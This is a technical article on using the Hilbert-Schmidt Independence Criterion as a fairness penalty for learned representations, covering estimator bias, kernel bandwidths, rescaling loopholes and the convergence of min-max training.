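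Sadeghi and colleagues use "all modes of dependence" to mean every linear and non-linear relation, not only linear or monotonic ones. HSIC with characteristic kernels accounts for all of these. The simplified measure they optimise transforms only S, so it needs an extra assumption to do the same.

### HSIC as an adversary with a formula

A real pair (z, s) consists of an applicant's vector and the same applicant's attribute. A shuffled pair combines the vector with the attribute of another applicant chosen at random, so its two parts are independent. An adversary chooses a function h that gives each pair a score h(z, s), and tries to make the average score of real pairs exceed that of shuffled pairs by as much as possible.

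Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, describe the MMD between two distributions as the largest difference in mean that any function of norm at most 1 can achieve. HSIC is the squared MMD between real and shuffled pairs, using the product kernel k(z, z′) · l(s, s′), for which *Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels* (2012) derives the explicit formula. So

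√HSIC = max over ‖h‖ ≤ 1 of ( average of h on real pairs − average of h on shuffled pairs ).

This is the inner maximisation of a min-max problem, and it can be solved without training. In an RKHS, the average of h over a distribution is the inner product of h with that distribution's average similarity function. The difference in means is therefore the inner product of h with D, the difference between the two average similarity functions. Among h of norm 1, this is largest when h points in the same direction as D, so the best adversary is D/‖D‖ and its difference in means is ‖D‖.

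In the age example, the best adversary is h(a, b) = b · f(a), where f is −0.66 for the middle-aged and −0.07 for everyone else. Its score difference is 2/9 × 0.595 = 0.132, which is the square root of 0.0175. The simple bump exp(−a²/2), which also has norm 1, gives a score difference of 0.087 when its sign is reversed.

An encoder trained on HSIC thus always faces the best adversary in the family for the data at hand, so the adversary can't lag behind the encoder and there is no need to balance two learning rates. But the family is fixed, while a neural adversary can learn new features. Only the inner problem of finding the best adversary has a formula, so training must still search for the best encoder.

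*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) also interprets HSIC as the average of Cov(f(Z), g(S))² over random functions f and g. These are drawn from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, with k and l as their covariances. An encoder that lowers HSIC makes typical random functions of Z and S less correlated, but it may leave some unusual function of Z highly correlated with S.

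### Related measures

Several other measures use the same covariances. One of them, the constrained covariance, is the largest Cov(f(Z), g(S)) over functions of norm at most 1, which equals the operator's largest singular value. HSIC is the sum of all the squared singular values. If S has two values, there is only one non-zero singular value, so HSIC is exactly the square of the constrained covariance. If S has ten age bands, there can be nine non-zero singular values, and the constrained covariance depends only on the largest. *Kernel Methods for Measuring Independence* (Gretton et al.) reports that the Hilbert-Schmidt norm also did better at independent component analysis, which separates mixed signals.

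Kernel canonical correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of f(Z) and g(S), so it measures the largest correlation between them. Without regularization, this fails on a finite sample. If no two people have the same vector, a Gaussian RKHS contains a function for any choice of values at those vectors, so some f satisfies f(zᵢ) = g(sᵢ) for every person and the correlation is 1 whatever the data. The usual remedy adds κ‖f‖² to the variance of f(Z) and κ‖g‖² to the variance of g(S). The weight κ needs tuning and must shrink as the sample grows.

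Maximal correlation, which Alfréd Rényi studied in 1959, uses no kernels and takes the largest correlation over all functions with finite, positive variance. It lies between 0 and 1, is 0 only under independence, and is 1 whenever one variable determines the other. Fukumizu and colleagues also normalise, but they sum the squared singular values instead of taking the largest. They prove that for suitable kernels the population value does not depend on the kernel and equals the mean square contingency, a classical measure for tables of counts.

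| Measure | What it maximises or sums | Normalised? | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Largest difference in mean between two distributions, over functions of norm at most 1 | No | 0.595 (between the B = 1 and B = 0 groups) |
| HSIC | Sum of squared covariances over two bases | No | 0.0175 |
| Constrained covariance | Largest covariance over functions of norm at most 1 | No | 0.132 |
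| Kernel canonical correlation | Largest correlation over two RKHSs | Yes, apart from κ | 1 at κ = 0, 0.92 at κ = 0.01, 0.55 at κ = 0.1 |
| Maximal correlation | Largest correlation over all functions | Yes | 1 |
| Normalised measure of Fukumizu and colleagues | Sum of squared singular values of the correlation operator | Yes | 1 |

B is completely determined by A, but only the normalised measures make this obvious. An HSIC of 0.0175 looks small, but a reader cannot tell whether it is without knowing the kernels and the group sizes.

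Distance correlation, which Adeli and colleagues used to measure the dependence left after training, is a normalized form of HSIC. Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that distance covariance is HSIC with kernels built from distances, and *Large-Scale Kernel Methods for Independence Testing* (2016) expresses distance correlation as HSIC(Z, S) divided by √(HSIC(Z, Z) · HSIC(S, S)).

### Conditional versions for equalized odds

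Equalized odds requires Z to be independent of S given Y. If Y is binary, one can compute HSIC separately among the good performers (Y = 1) and the rest (Y = 0), then add the two values. The sum is zero only if both values are zero. But each group has less data than the whole, and a minibatch might contain only a few women with Y = 1.

That doesn't work if Y is a continuous performance score, since hardly any two applicants share a value. Fukumizu and colleagues instead extend the partial covariance of classical statistics, which removes from the covariance of Z and S whatever Y accounts for. In their normalised form, the operator for Z and S given Y is

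V(Z, S | Y) = V(Z, S) − V(Z, Y) · V(Y, S).

A zero operator guarantees only that the conditional covariances average zero across the values of Y, which is not enough here. Suppose half of each gender are good performers. Among the good performers, Z is 1 for men and 0 for women, and among the rest the reverse is true. The covariance of Z and S is then 1/4 in the first group and −1/4 in the second, which averages to zero. But an employer that interviews everyone with Z = 1 would interview all of the men who are good performers and none of the women who are. Fukumizu and colleagues solve this by replacing Z with (Z, Y) and S with (S, Y). A function of (Z, Y) can change sign with Y, so the two covariances no longer cancel.

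Behnam and Wang reduce the computation by predicting each variable from the conditioning variable with kernel regression, then computing the ordinary HSIC of the residuals. They want to learn representations that work across different environments, such as hospitals, and one of their conditions is that the representation be independent of the environment given the target. Replacing the environment with S gives the condition for equalized odds.

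The proof that the method works assumes additive noise, so the residuals must be independent of the conditioning variable. A binary S breaks this assumption whenever base rates differ. If 60% of good performers are men but only 30% of the rest, the residual of S is 0.4 or −0.6 in the first group and 0.7 or −0.3 in the second, so it reveals Y. If the residual of Z also reveals Y, HSIC will be positive even when equalized odds holds exactly. The method can also miss violations of equalized odds. In the example where Z changes sign with Y, the regressions remove nothing and the residuals have an HSIC of zero. When Y is binary, computing HSIC separately for each value of Y is simpler and safer.

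### What a small positive value rules out

Training rarely brings HSIC to exactly zero. For a positive value, the guarantee is

|Cov(f(Z), g(S))| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖g‖ · √HSIC.

*Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (Greenfeld and Shalit, 2020), which uses HSIC to make prediction errors independent of the inputs, states this bound without the square root. The age example shows that the root is necessary, since functions of norm 1 reach a covariance of 0.132 while HSIC is only 0.0175. The root also makes the guarantee much weaker, because an HSIC of 0.0001 allows covariances of up to 0.01. *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) bases its own bounds on the version without the root.

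With equal numbers of men and women and a linear kernel on S, the bound limits the difference between the groups' average scores to 4 · ‖f‖ · √HSIC, but the norm of an employer's score f can be arbitrarily large. A Gaussian kernel's RKHS contains only continuous functions, so a hard cut-off such as "interview if the score exceeds 0.5" has no finite norm under that kernel. The bound therefore does not directly limit the demographic parity gap.

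For example, suppose Z is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and the probability that an applicant is a man is (1 + cos 6z)/2. The line then alternates between mostly male and mostly female bands, each about half a unit wide. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on Z and a linear kernel on S, HSIC is about 0.0000004. But an employer that interviews everyone in the mostly male bands has a parity gap of 64 points, and the best adversary has a cross-entropy loss of 0.39, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A function in the RKHS needs a norm of at least 240 to produce a 64-point difference between men's and women's average scores. If men and women instead had unit-variance normal distributions far enough apart to allow the same parity gap, HSIC would be 0.031, about 70,000 times as large.

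Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur show that, for kernels that depend only on the difference between two points, HSIC is a weighted sum of squared differences between the characteristic functions of real and shuffled pairs. A Gaussian kernel gives every frequency a positive weight, so any dependence makes HSIC positive, but the weight falls off very fast at high frequencies, so dependence there adds little. Gretton and colleagues had already warned in *Kernel Constrained Covariance for Dependence Measurement* (2005) that strongly dependent variables can have a constrained covariance close to zero when their densities are not smooth. *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024) shows that HSIC is a lower bound on mutual information, the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S. An upper bound would be more useful to a data company, since a small lower bound does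 not limit how much Z reveals about S.

A smaller bandwidth helps. At 0.2, the HSIC of the banded representation is 0.0086, about 20,000 times its value at 1. But the usual rule, the median heuristic, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between data points, which here is 0.95. Fukumizu and colleagues tested this rule on samples of 200 points whose two coordinates were uncorrelated but dependent, with a rotation angle that controlled the strength of the dependence. At 9 degrees, an HSIC test with the median heuristic wrongly accepted independence in 63 of 100 samples. When they instead chose the bandwidth by matching the statistic's variance to its theoretical value, the test made this error in 1 of 100.

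*Learning Representations for Independence Testing* reports that, on natural images, often no Gaussian kernel performs well on the raw data, but Gaussian kernels on learned representations do. This is only partly reassuring for fair representations, because training on HSIC changes the learned representation Z to make the kernel's measured dependence small. An encoder can achieve that by moving information about S to frequencies to which the kernel gives little weight.

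## The case for minimising HSIC by stochastic gradient descent

HSIC is a convenient training loss because it needs no second network, although a fixed kernel can overlook some dependence. Each training step computes representations for a minibatch of m people, fills in the similarity tables K and L, and adds λ times the HSIC estimate to the target loss. Greenfeld and Shalit note that automatic differentiation can then supply the gradient if the kernels are differentiable, so any neural encoder can be used. They also note that this loss depends on pairs of people, so it is not a sum of individual losses.

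With a Gaussian kernel on Z, the downhill step moves person i's representation in the direction

Σⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ · Kᵢⱼ · (zᵢ − zⱼ),

where L̃ is the centred table of attribute similarities. If i and j are both men, L̃ᵢⱼ is positive and the step pushes their vectors apart. If one is a man and the other a woman, L̃ᵢⱼ is negative and the step pulls them together. These forces mix the two groups until the pushes and pulls cancel.

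The same loss works for attributes of any type, since only the kernel on S has to change. For gender or ten age bands, a delta kernel is suitable, which is Behnam and Wang's choice for discrete variables. It equals 1 if two people share a value and 0 otherwise. For exact age, one can use a Gaussian kernel. An adversary would need a classifier for gender or age bands and a regression model for exact age, where squared error detects only changes in the mean.

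The method has also been used beyond fairness in the usual sense. *Bipartite Graph Variational Auto-Encoder with Fair Latent Representation* (2024) penalises HSIC between the latent coordinates of an ecological network and a protected variable to account for sampling bias. After training, it checks the result with an HSIC independence test, but passing may only mean that the sample was too small to detect the remaining dependence.

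### Origins in kernel regression

The first HSIC fairness penalties did not need gradient descent. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, started from an earlier classifier that penalised mutual information between its predictions and the sensitive attribute. That penalty had no closed-form solution and could handle only one sensitive variable at a time. With HSIC and a linear model, the best weights are

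W = (XᵀX + λI + (μ/n²) XᵀSSᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where X and S are centred, λ here controls ordinary regularisation and μ is the fairness weight. The last term in the brackets penalises combinations of inputs that covary with S. Setting μ to zero gives ordinary ridge regression. A kernel version replaces X and S with tables of similarities and handles non-linear relations.

They tested the method on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute, then with gender and race together, averaging over 25 runs. The kernel version reached a low classification error with almost no measured dependence. On survey data about contraceptive use among 1,473 married women in Indonesia, they could make the dependence as small as they liked with a 2–5% increase in classification error.

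Because the kernel on the predictions is linear, zero HSIC means only that the average prediction is the same for every value of S. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) makes the same choice and states this consequence explicitly. A model could still predict the same average income for men and women but a wider spread for one gender, and the top 10% of predicted earners might then all be of that gender.

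Li and colleagues showed that the penalty is equivalent to changing the prior of a Gaussian process, so they could choose the kernel's parameters by maximum likelihood instead of cross-validation. On data about violent crime in 1,993 US communities, with race as the sensitive attribute, the penalty reduced their measure of unfairness from 0.050 to 0.0024 but raised the root mean squared error from 0.627 to 0.766.

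They also object to fair representations themselves. In a simulation, the sensitive attribute was s = (x₁ + z)/√2 for an unobserved z, and the true outcome was sign((x₁ − z)s) · |x₂|, which is independent of s. Removing from x₁ everything correlated with s leaves (x₁ − z)/2. This remainder is independent of the outcome, and a model trained on the cleaned inputs explained none of the outcome's variance. A Gaussian process with a strong penalty on its predictions explained 53% of the variance, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with s.

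The example is a good argument against cleaning each input separately, but not against learned encoders. An encoder that receives x₁, x₂ and s can compute z and therefore output the true outcome, which is perfectly informative and independent of s. Li and colleagues' penalty, however, protects only one model's predictions, as does an adversary that receives only the prediction.

Pérez-Suay and colleagues did propose a method for representations. It looks for a projection V of the data that maximises

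HSIC(XV, X) / HSIC(XV, S),

so that the projected data stay informative about X but not about S. The solution comes from a generalised eigenvalue problem. With gender and race as sensitive variables, the dependence on Adult was several orders of magnitude lower than with principal component analysis, at a similar classification error. As Sadeghi and colleagues point out, however, the ratio gives a single point on the trade-off curve, whereas a weighted difference gives a point for each weight. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) uses a difference: each of its components maximises squared covariance with the target minus η times HSIC with the sensitive attribute.

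### The cost of kernel matrices

Kernel regression needs a matrix with a row and a column for every training example. For Adult's 32,561 training records, the matrix would have about a billion entries and take up 8.5 gigabytes in double precision. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of examples. Pérez-Suay and colleagues fitted their models on 5,000 records.

Stochastic training doesn't invert any matrices and only needs a table for the minibatch, with 16,384 entries when m = 128. The computation for HSIC grows with m², as *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2007) notes for its test. This computation is negligible when training a large image encoder. Shkabrii and colleagues measured about 3% extra training time for HSIC and another update together.

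For larger samples, random Fourier features avoid the table. They replace a Gaussian kernel on Z with an inner product of D random waves,

φ(z) = √(2/D) · cos(Θz + b),

where the entries of Θ are normal with standard deviation 1/σ and those of b are uniform between 0 and 2π. HSIC is then approximately the sum of squared covariances between these D features and the features of S, and for a fixed D the cost grows in proportion to m instead of m². Sadeghi and colleagues use random features to scale up their exact solution. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, use them to speed up a measure of dependence between two learned representations.

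For a minibatch of 128, using a thousand random features would be slower than computing the exact kernel matrix. A fixed, finite set of features also cannot form a characteristic kernel, so in theory an encoder could retain sensitive information that none of the features detects. Drawing new features at every step avoids this problem but adds noise.

### Quadrianto and colleagues' translated data

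Quadrianto, Sharmanska and Thomas (2018), in *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain*, applied HSIC to neural encoders. Their encoder turns each input x into a fair version x̃ of the same type, such as a photograph or a census record. People can then see what the encoder changed.

Their loss has four parts:

prediction loss + λ₁ · ‖x − x̃‖² + λ₂ · [HSIC(P, S) − HSIC(R, S)].

The first part keeps x̃, the fair version of x, useful for predicting Y, and the second keeps it close to x. P contains features of x̃, and minimising its HSIC with the attribute S makes x̃ independent of S. R contains the residuals, the features of x minus those of x̃. Maximising their HSIC with S encourages the encoder to remove information about S. The features come from a pretrained network for images and are random Fourier features for tabular data.

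Both HSIC terms use only data from people with Y = 1, so the goal is equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true positive rates.

For the Adult dataset, they trained the encoder on 28,222 records and tested on 15,000, repeating this for ten splits. The encoder and decoder each had one hidden layer of 40 units. They then fitted new classifiers to the original data, the translated data and the vectors from an adversarial encoder designed by Beutel and colleagues, which had the same architecture and number of training iterations. The gaps below are differences in true positive rate, in percentage points.

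| Result on Adult | Original data | Translated with HSIC | Adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, logistic regression | 85.1% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Gap, logistic regression | 9.2 ± 2.3 | 5.6 ± 2.5 | 5.9 ± 4.6 |
| Gap, linear support vector machine | 8.2 ± 2.3 | 4.9 ± 2.8 | 6.7 ± 4.7 |
| Gap, logistic regression on reweighted data | 14.9 ± 1.3 | 1.7 ± 1.3 | 4.9 ± 3.3 |

With ordinary logistic regression, the HSIC method cut the gap by about 40% and lost less than one point of accuracy. It was about as fair as the adversarial encoder and more accurate. The extra accuracy can't confidently be credited to HSIC, because the method also differs from the adversarial encoder in its reconstruction term and in producing data instead of latent vectors. All the classifiers were linear, so the experiment doesn't show what an employer could recover with a more flexible one. A classifier with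 the fairness constraint built in, fitted to the original data, had a gap of only 1.8 points at 85.0% accuracy, but its solver failed on four of the ten splits.

From their original records, a classifier wrongly predicted that some people were low earners, but it classified them correctly from the translated records. Comparing the two sets of records shows that, for these people, the encoder reduced the "wife" category of relationship status, an obvious proxy for gender, and left race mostly unchanged.

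### Bias in a minibatch

Quadrianto and colleagues mainly used the usual estimate, tr(KHLH)/(m − 1)², which is too high on average. Suppose Z and S are independent and every person has similarity 1 to themselves. Let a be the average similarity between the representations of two different people, and b the same average for S. (These are the squared norms of the average similarity functions.) The trace of the centred K is then (m − 1)(1 − a) on average, and that of the centred L is (m − 1)(1 − b). Because the matching of representations to attributes is random, the expected value of tr(KHLH) is the product of these traces divided by m − 1. So the estimate has mean

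(1 − a)(1 − b) / (m − 1),

or roughly (1/m)(1 − a)(1 − b), although the true HSIC is zero. With m = 128 and a = b = 0.5, this is 0.002.

That is comparable in size to the dependence that training has to remove. Suppose men and women are equally common and their representations have unit-variance normal distributions, just far enough apart to allow a parity gap of ten percentage points. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 on Z and a linear kernel on S, the true HSIC is 0.00076. If the two distributions were identical, the usual estimate from minibatches of 128 would average 0.00083.

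This error affects training because it depends on the encoder through a. It shrinks as people's representations become more similar, and it disappears when they are all the same. The gradient therefore pushes the encoder towards collapse, even when the encoder is already fair.

In a minibatch of 64 men and 64 women with a delta kernel on gender, every entry of L̃ is +½ for two people of the same gender and −½ otherwise, so each man is pushed away by the 63 other men and pulled closer by the 64 women. His pairing with himself adds no push, because he can't be pushed away from his own position. If the groups are already well mixed, the other forces cancel on average, leaving one surplus pull. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, since the surplus is there in every minibatch, but using larger minibatches does.

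In the objective of Quadrianto and colleagues, the bias also enters the residual term, with the opposite sign. There it rewards greater spread in the residuals, whether or not they depend on S.

### The unbiased estimate

Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, derived an estimate without this bias. They were using HSIC to select informative features, work they continued in *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012). They set the diagonals of K and L to zero, so that nobody is compared with themselves, and compute

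1/(m(m − 3)) · [ tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2/(m − 2) · 1ᵀKL1 ],

where 1 is a vector of ones. The three terms correspond to the three expectations in the definition of HSIC, with divisors that count only combinations of different people. The formula needs at least four people, and it can be negative.

In the minibatch above, the weights on the forces become 64/127 for each of the 63 men and −63/127 for each of the 64 women. They sum to zero, so there is no surplus pull.

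For a fixed kernel, this also removes the bias from the gradient. The estimate's average over random minibatches equals HSIC at every setting of the encoder's parameters, so its average gradient equals the gradient of HSIC (for smooth, bounded kernels such as the Gaussian). The steps are still noisy, but noise, unlike bias, averages out over many steps. In the example with two normal groups, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.0007 when Z and S are independent, as large as the HSIC value at which a ten-point gap is possible.

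*Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) dismisses the bias as no concern for its purposes, while noting that the unbiased estimate takes the same amount of computation. That paper maximises HSIC, so its values are presumably far from zero. Fairness training aims for zero, where the average value of the usual estimate is entirely bias. Quadrianto and colleagues tested both estimates on photographs of celebrities, with gender as the attribute and "attractive" as the target. The gap was 33.8 points with the original images, 22.8 with the usual estimate and 18.7 with the unbiased one, and the two estimates gave almost the same accuracy (80.3% and 80.2%). Their minibatches held 80 images, of which only the "attractive" ones counted towards HSIC, so the bias should have been larger than in the examples above. They report no spread over repeated runs, so some of the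 difference may be due to chance.

### Bandwidths computed from the minibatch

The proof that the estimate is unbiased requires each similarity to depend only on the two people being compared. The proof fails if the bandwidth is computed from the minibatch, because one unusual applicant then changes the similarities between all the others. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) computes the bandwidth this way, setting the variance of its Gaussian kernel to a quarter of the average pairwise distance within the minibatch.

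The unbiased estimate still has mean zero when Z and S are independent, because the bandwidth of Z then carries no information about which vectors are matched with which attributes. When they are dependent, the mean is generally off by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/m, and it is no longer the HSIC of any one kernel.

A further problem is that code often treats the bandwidth as a constant when computing the gradient. Each step can then lower the HSIC estimate by shrinking Z, but the bandwidth for the next minibatch shrinks in proportion, which cancels the reduction. The encoder may keep shrinking Z without making it any fairer. Differentiating through the bandwidth removes this drift but not the error in the mean.

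### Hiding dependence by shrinking Z

With a fixed bandwidth, shrinking Z reduces HSIC. In the age example, where B = A², HSIC is 0.0175 with Z = A and S = B. With Z = 0.1A, all the vectors lie within 0.2 of one another, so a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 is close to 1 for every pair, and HSIC falls to 0.0000037. But Z still determines S, and an employer can recover the original vectors by multiplying by ten.

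HSIC falls so steeply because the two groups have the same mean, which makes it shrink with the fourth power of the scale of Z. If the means differ, it shrinks with the square, so dividing Z by ten makes HSIC about a hundred times smaller.

The basic objective does not discourage shrinking the encoder's output to reduce HSIC. Multiplying the weights in the encoder's last layer by 0.1 and those in the target predictor's first layer by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. If this rescaling is repeated on the encoder that would be best without a fairness term, the target loss stays at its minimum and HSIC approaches zero, so the total approaches (1 − λ) times the lowest possible target loss. No encoder can do better than that for any λ below 1. The encoders closest to the global optimum can therefore be as unfair as one trained without the penalty, and a training run that stops far from the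 optimum may give a fairer representation.

The early kernel methods largely avoided this problem. Pérez-Suay and colleagues and Li and colleagues apply the penalty to the prediction, and shrinking a prediction tenfold raises its squared error. For representations, Pérez-Suay and colleagues use a ratio in which the scale cancels. Quadrianto and colleagues scale their image features to length 1 and require x̃ to resemble x. On Adult, the weight on resemblance was only 0.0001, against 100 on the HSIC terms, so that requirement may have had little effect. The problem is most serious when the encoder outputs an unconstrained latent vector, which is the usual case.

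It is less clear how far real training goes in this direction. Weight decay discourages the large weights that the target predictor would need, and a finite number of small steps limits the shrinkage. Shkabrii and colleagues fix the bandwidth in advance and report that every value from 2 to 10 cut the parity gap on face images by 53–65%. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) varied the bandwidths of a related kernel penalty from 0.5 to 20 on Adult and found stable results except at the smallest values. This is weaker evidence for representations because the penalty applies to the model's predictions instead of a free latent vector.

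### Remedies for rescaling

Li and colleagues had already warned that HSIC depends on units and kernel parameters, so one can lower it without reducing unfairness. Full normalisation, as in the measure of Fukumizu and colleagues, would leave their regression problem without a closed-form solution, so they normalise only the side of S. The penalty then becomes the share of the prediction's variance that functions of S can explain, which for a rich enough kernel doesn't depend on that kernel's parameters. In their simulations it gave a better trade-off between error and dependence than plain HSIC. But it doesn't normalise the scale of the other variable, which in representation learning is Z.

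Gradient training does not need a closed-form solution, so it can use a fully normalised measure. *"Dependency Bottleneck" in Auto-encoding Architectures* (2018) and Sreekumar and Boddeti normalise HSIC in the same way as distance correlation, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. Normalising solves less of the problem than it appears to, as the age example shows.

| Measure of dependence between Z and B | Z = A | Z = 0.1A |
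|---|---|---|
| HSIC, bandwidth 1 | 0.0175 | 0.0000037 |
| Normalised HSIC, bandwidth 1 | 0.26 | 0.0025 |
| Measure of Fukumizu and colleagues, bandwidth 1, regularisation 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.016 |
| HSIC, bandwidth 1, after scaling Z to variance 1 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| HSIC, bandwidth equal to the median distance | 0.0175 | 0.0175 |

Normalised HSIC still falls by a factor of about a hundred. When all distances are much smaller than the bandwidth, a Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one, so the measure responds only to linear functions of Z. The covariance of A and B is zero, so there is no linear dependence to detect. An encoder trained on normalised HSIC with a fixed bandwidth could therefore shrink Z until the measure detects only linear dependence. The measure of Fukumizu and colleagues would resist this effect without regularisation, but finite samples require some.

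Fixing the variance of Z works in this example, but it matters how this is done. Sreekumar and Boddeti divide each vector by its own length, which fixes its distance from the origin but not from the other vectors. If the encoder output (1, 0.1A), HSIC with bandwidth 1 would still be only 0.000005 after that division. Scaling each coordinate to variance 1 across the dataset prevents this, but the encoder could still output the coordinates T and T + 0.1B, where T has variance 1 and is unrelated to S. Both coordinates have variance close to 1, and their difference reveals B. Whitening, which transforms Z so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, prevents this too.

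The other option is to set the bandwidth from the data. Behnam and Wang use the median heuristic, so their bandwidth shrinks along with Z. If "distance" in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* means unsquared distance, its rule only partly compensates for a shrinking Z, because the kernel's variance shrinks in proportion to Z while squared distances shrink with the square of Z. The encoder can then still reduce HSIC by shrinking Z. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) also found the median heuristic ineffective for models with many inputs because of numerical instability.

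Pérez-Suay and colleagues chose the bandwidth on S to maximise the measured dependence. Choosing the bandwidth on Z the same way would stop an encoder from exploiting one badly chosen bandwidth, but it would also bring back an adversary, though one with a single parameter.

Whitening and adaptive bandwidths both bias the HSIC estimate if they are computed from the current minibatch. A reasonable compromise is to compute the whitening transform or the bandwidth from a large separate sample and update it only after many steps. Between updates the kernel is fixed and the gradient is unbiased. The encoder can still lower HSIC by shrinking Z between updates, but the next update reverses that reduction.

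## Why gradient training is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum

A well-chosen kernel and an unbiased estimate make each gradient step more accurate, but they don't ensure that the steps lead to the best encoder. Sadeghi and colleagues objected in 2021 that methods like that of Quadrianto and colleagues minimise a non-convex loss by stochastic gradient descent, and so have no guarantee of reaching a global optimum. In 2019, Sadeghi and colleagues had raised a similar objection to adversarial training, adding that it is unstable and converges poorly. The two objections concern different mathematical problems, and much more can go wrong in adversarial training.

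### Minimisation and min-max

With fixed kernels, HSIC depends only on the encoder. The encoder and target predictor minimise the same loss, so training them means minimising a single function L(w), where w contains the parameters of both. L(w) is generally non-convex because the encoder multiplies weights from different layers together, but this is still an ordinary minimisation problem, like training an image classifier.

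Learning the representation becomes a min-max problem if we add a neural adversary or train the kernel to maximise HSIC. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) notes that min-max problems are at least as hard as minimisation, because minimising any function g(x) is a min-max problem with f(x, y) = g(x).

An adversary is easier to handle if its payoff is a concave function of its parameters, because every local maximum is then a global one. Logistic regression on Z has this property, since its cross-entropy is convex in its weights. So does the adversary behind HSIC, whose payoff is linear in the function h. Bernasconi and colleagues report that, for such problems, known algorithms find a suitable local solution in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of parameters and the accuracy required. The payoff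 of a neural adversary with hidden layers is generally not concave in its parameters.

### The game f(x, y) = xy

Suppose the encoder gives every man the vector x and every woman the vector −x. The adversary multiplies each person's vector by y to get a score. Its payoff is half the amount by which men's average score exceeds women's, which is xy. The encoder is trained to lower this payoff and the adversary to raise it. The fair solution is x = 0, with y = 0.

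If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the new values are x − ηy and y + ηx. The squared distance from the solution becomes

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With a step size of η = 0.1, the players' squared distance from the solution grows by 1% a step. After 100 steps they have circled the solution about one and a half times and are 1.64 times as far from it as when they started. A smaller η slows the growth but can't reverse it. If η shrinks over time at the usual rate, the players end up circling the solution at a distance that depends on where they began.

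The values of x and y circle because the encoder overshoots. While x is positive, the adversary keeps raising y, so y is largest when x reaches zero. The encoder's slope is y, so x continues past zero and the women's vectors become the larger ones. This makes y fall and eventually change sign, and the pattern repeats. When y = 0, the adversary does no better than chance at distinguishing men from women, but x is furthest from zero. Someone who stopped training because the adversary was at chance could therefore stop when the vectors differ most.

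Ordinary minimisation can't cycle like this, because every improvement lowers the same number. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, explain the difference through paths on which every move improves the mover's payoff. If each player in the xy game chooses between −1 and 1, starting at (1, 1), the encoder switches to x = −1, which lowers xy from 1 to −1. The adversary then switches to y = −1, which raises xy to 1 again. The encoder returns to x = 1 and the adversary returns to y = 1, so both are back where they started after four improvements.

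Cross-entropy doesn't remove the cycle. If the adversary is a logistic regression with weight y and no intercept, its payoff is −ln(1 + exp(−xy)). Up to a constant, this is the game that Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) call the Dirac-GAN in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (A GAN, or generative adversarial network, trains a generator of artificial data against a discriminator that tries to tell it from real data.) They prove that simultaneous steps move away from the solution at every learning rate, from any starting point except the solution itself. The adversary's payoff here is concave in y, so even a simple adversary doesn't make plain gradient descent-ascent converge. The algorithms with guarantees for concave payoffs use more careful steps.

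### Ways to stop the cycling

If the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to the encoder's new x instead of the old one, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant and the players follow an ellipse forever instead of spiraling outward. The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and applies it from the original point. This accounts for the other player's next move, so the players spiral inward.

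One can also change the game by penalising the adversary when small changes in Z cause large changes in its output. In the xy game, the adversary's slope is y, so a penalty of (γ/2)y² does this. These are the results of 100 steps from x = 1, y = 0 with η = 0.1.

| Method | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Alternating steps | 1.02 |
| Extra-gradient | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous steps, penalty with γ = 0.2 | 0.63 |

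For simultaneous steps the penalty works only if γ exceeds η, because it has to outweigh the 1% growth.

Mescheder and colleagues extended this to general GANs. With a penalty on the discriminator's squared gradient, both simultaneous and alternating steps converge to a solution, and the distance to it shrinks by at least a constant factor each step. The theorem requires small enough learning rates and a start close enough to the solution. It also assumes that the generator can reproduce the real data exactly, that the discriminator is then zero on and around the data, and that the discriminator is strong enough to detect any departure from the data.

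According to Mescheder and colleagues, Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training can converge locally without a penalty if the data has a smooth density and further conditions hold. Sadeghi and colleagues' 2019 summary of this work, that simultaneous steps do not converge without regularisation, is therefore too strong. The smooth-density condition excludes the xy game, where each group occupies a single point, and a deterministic encoder of census records, because finitely many distinct records give finitely many vectors.

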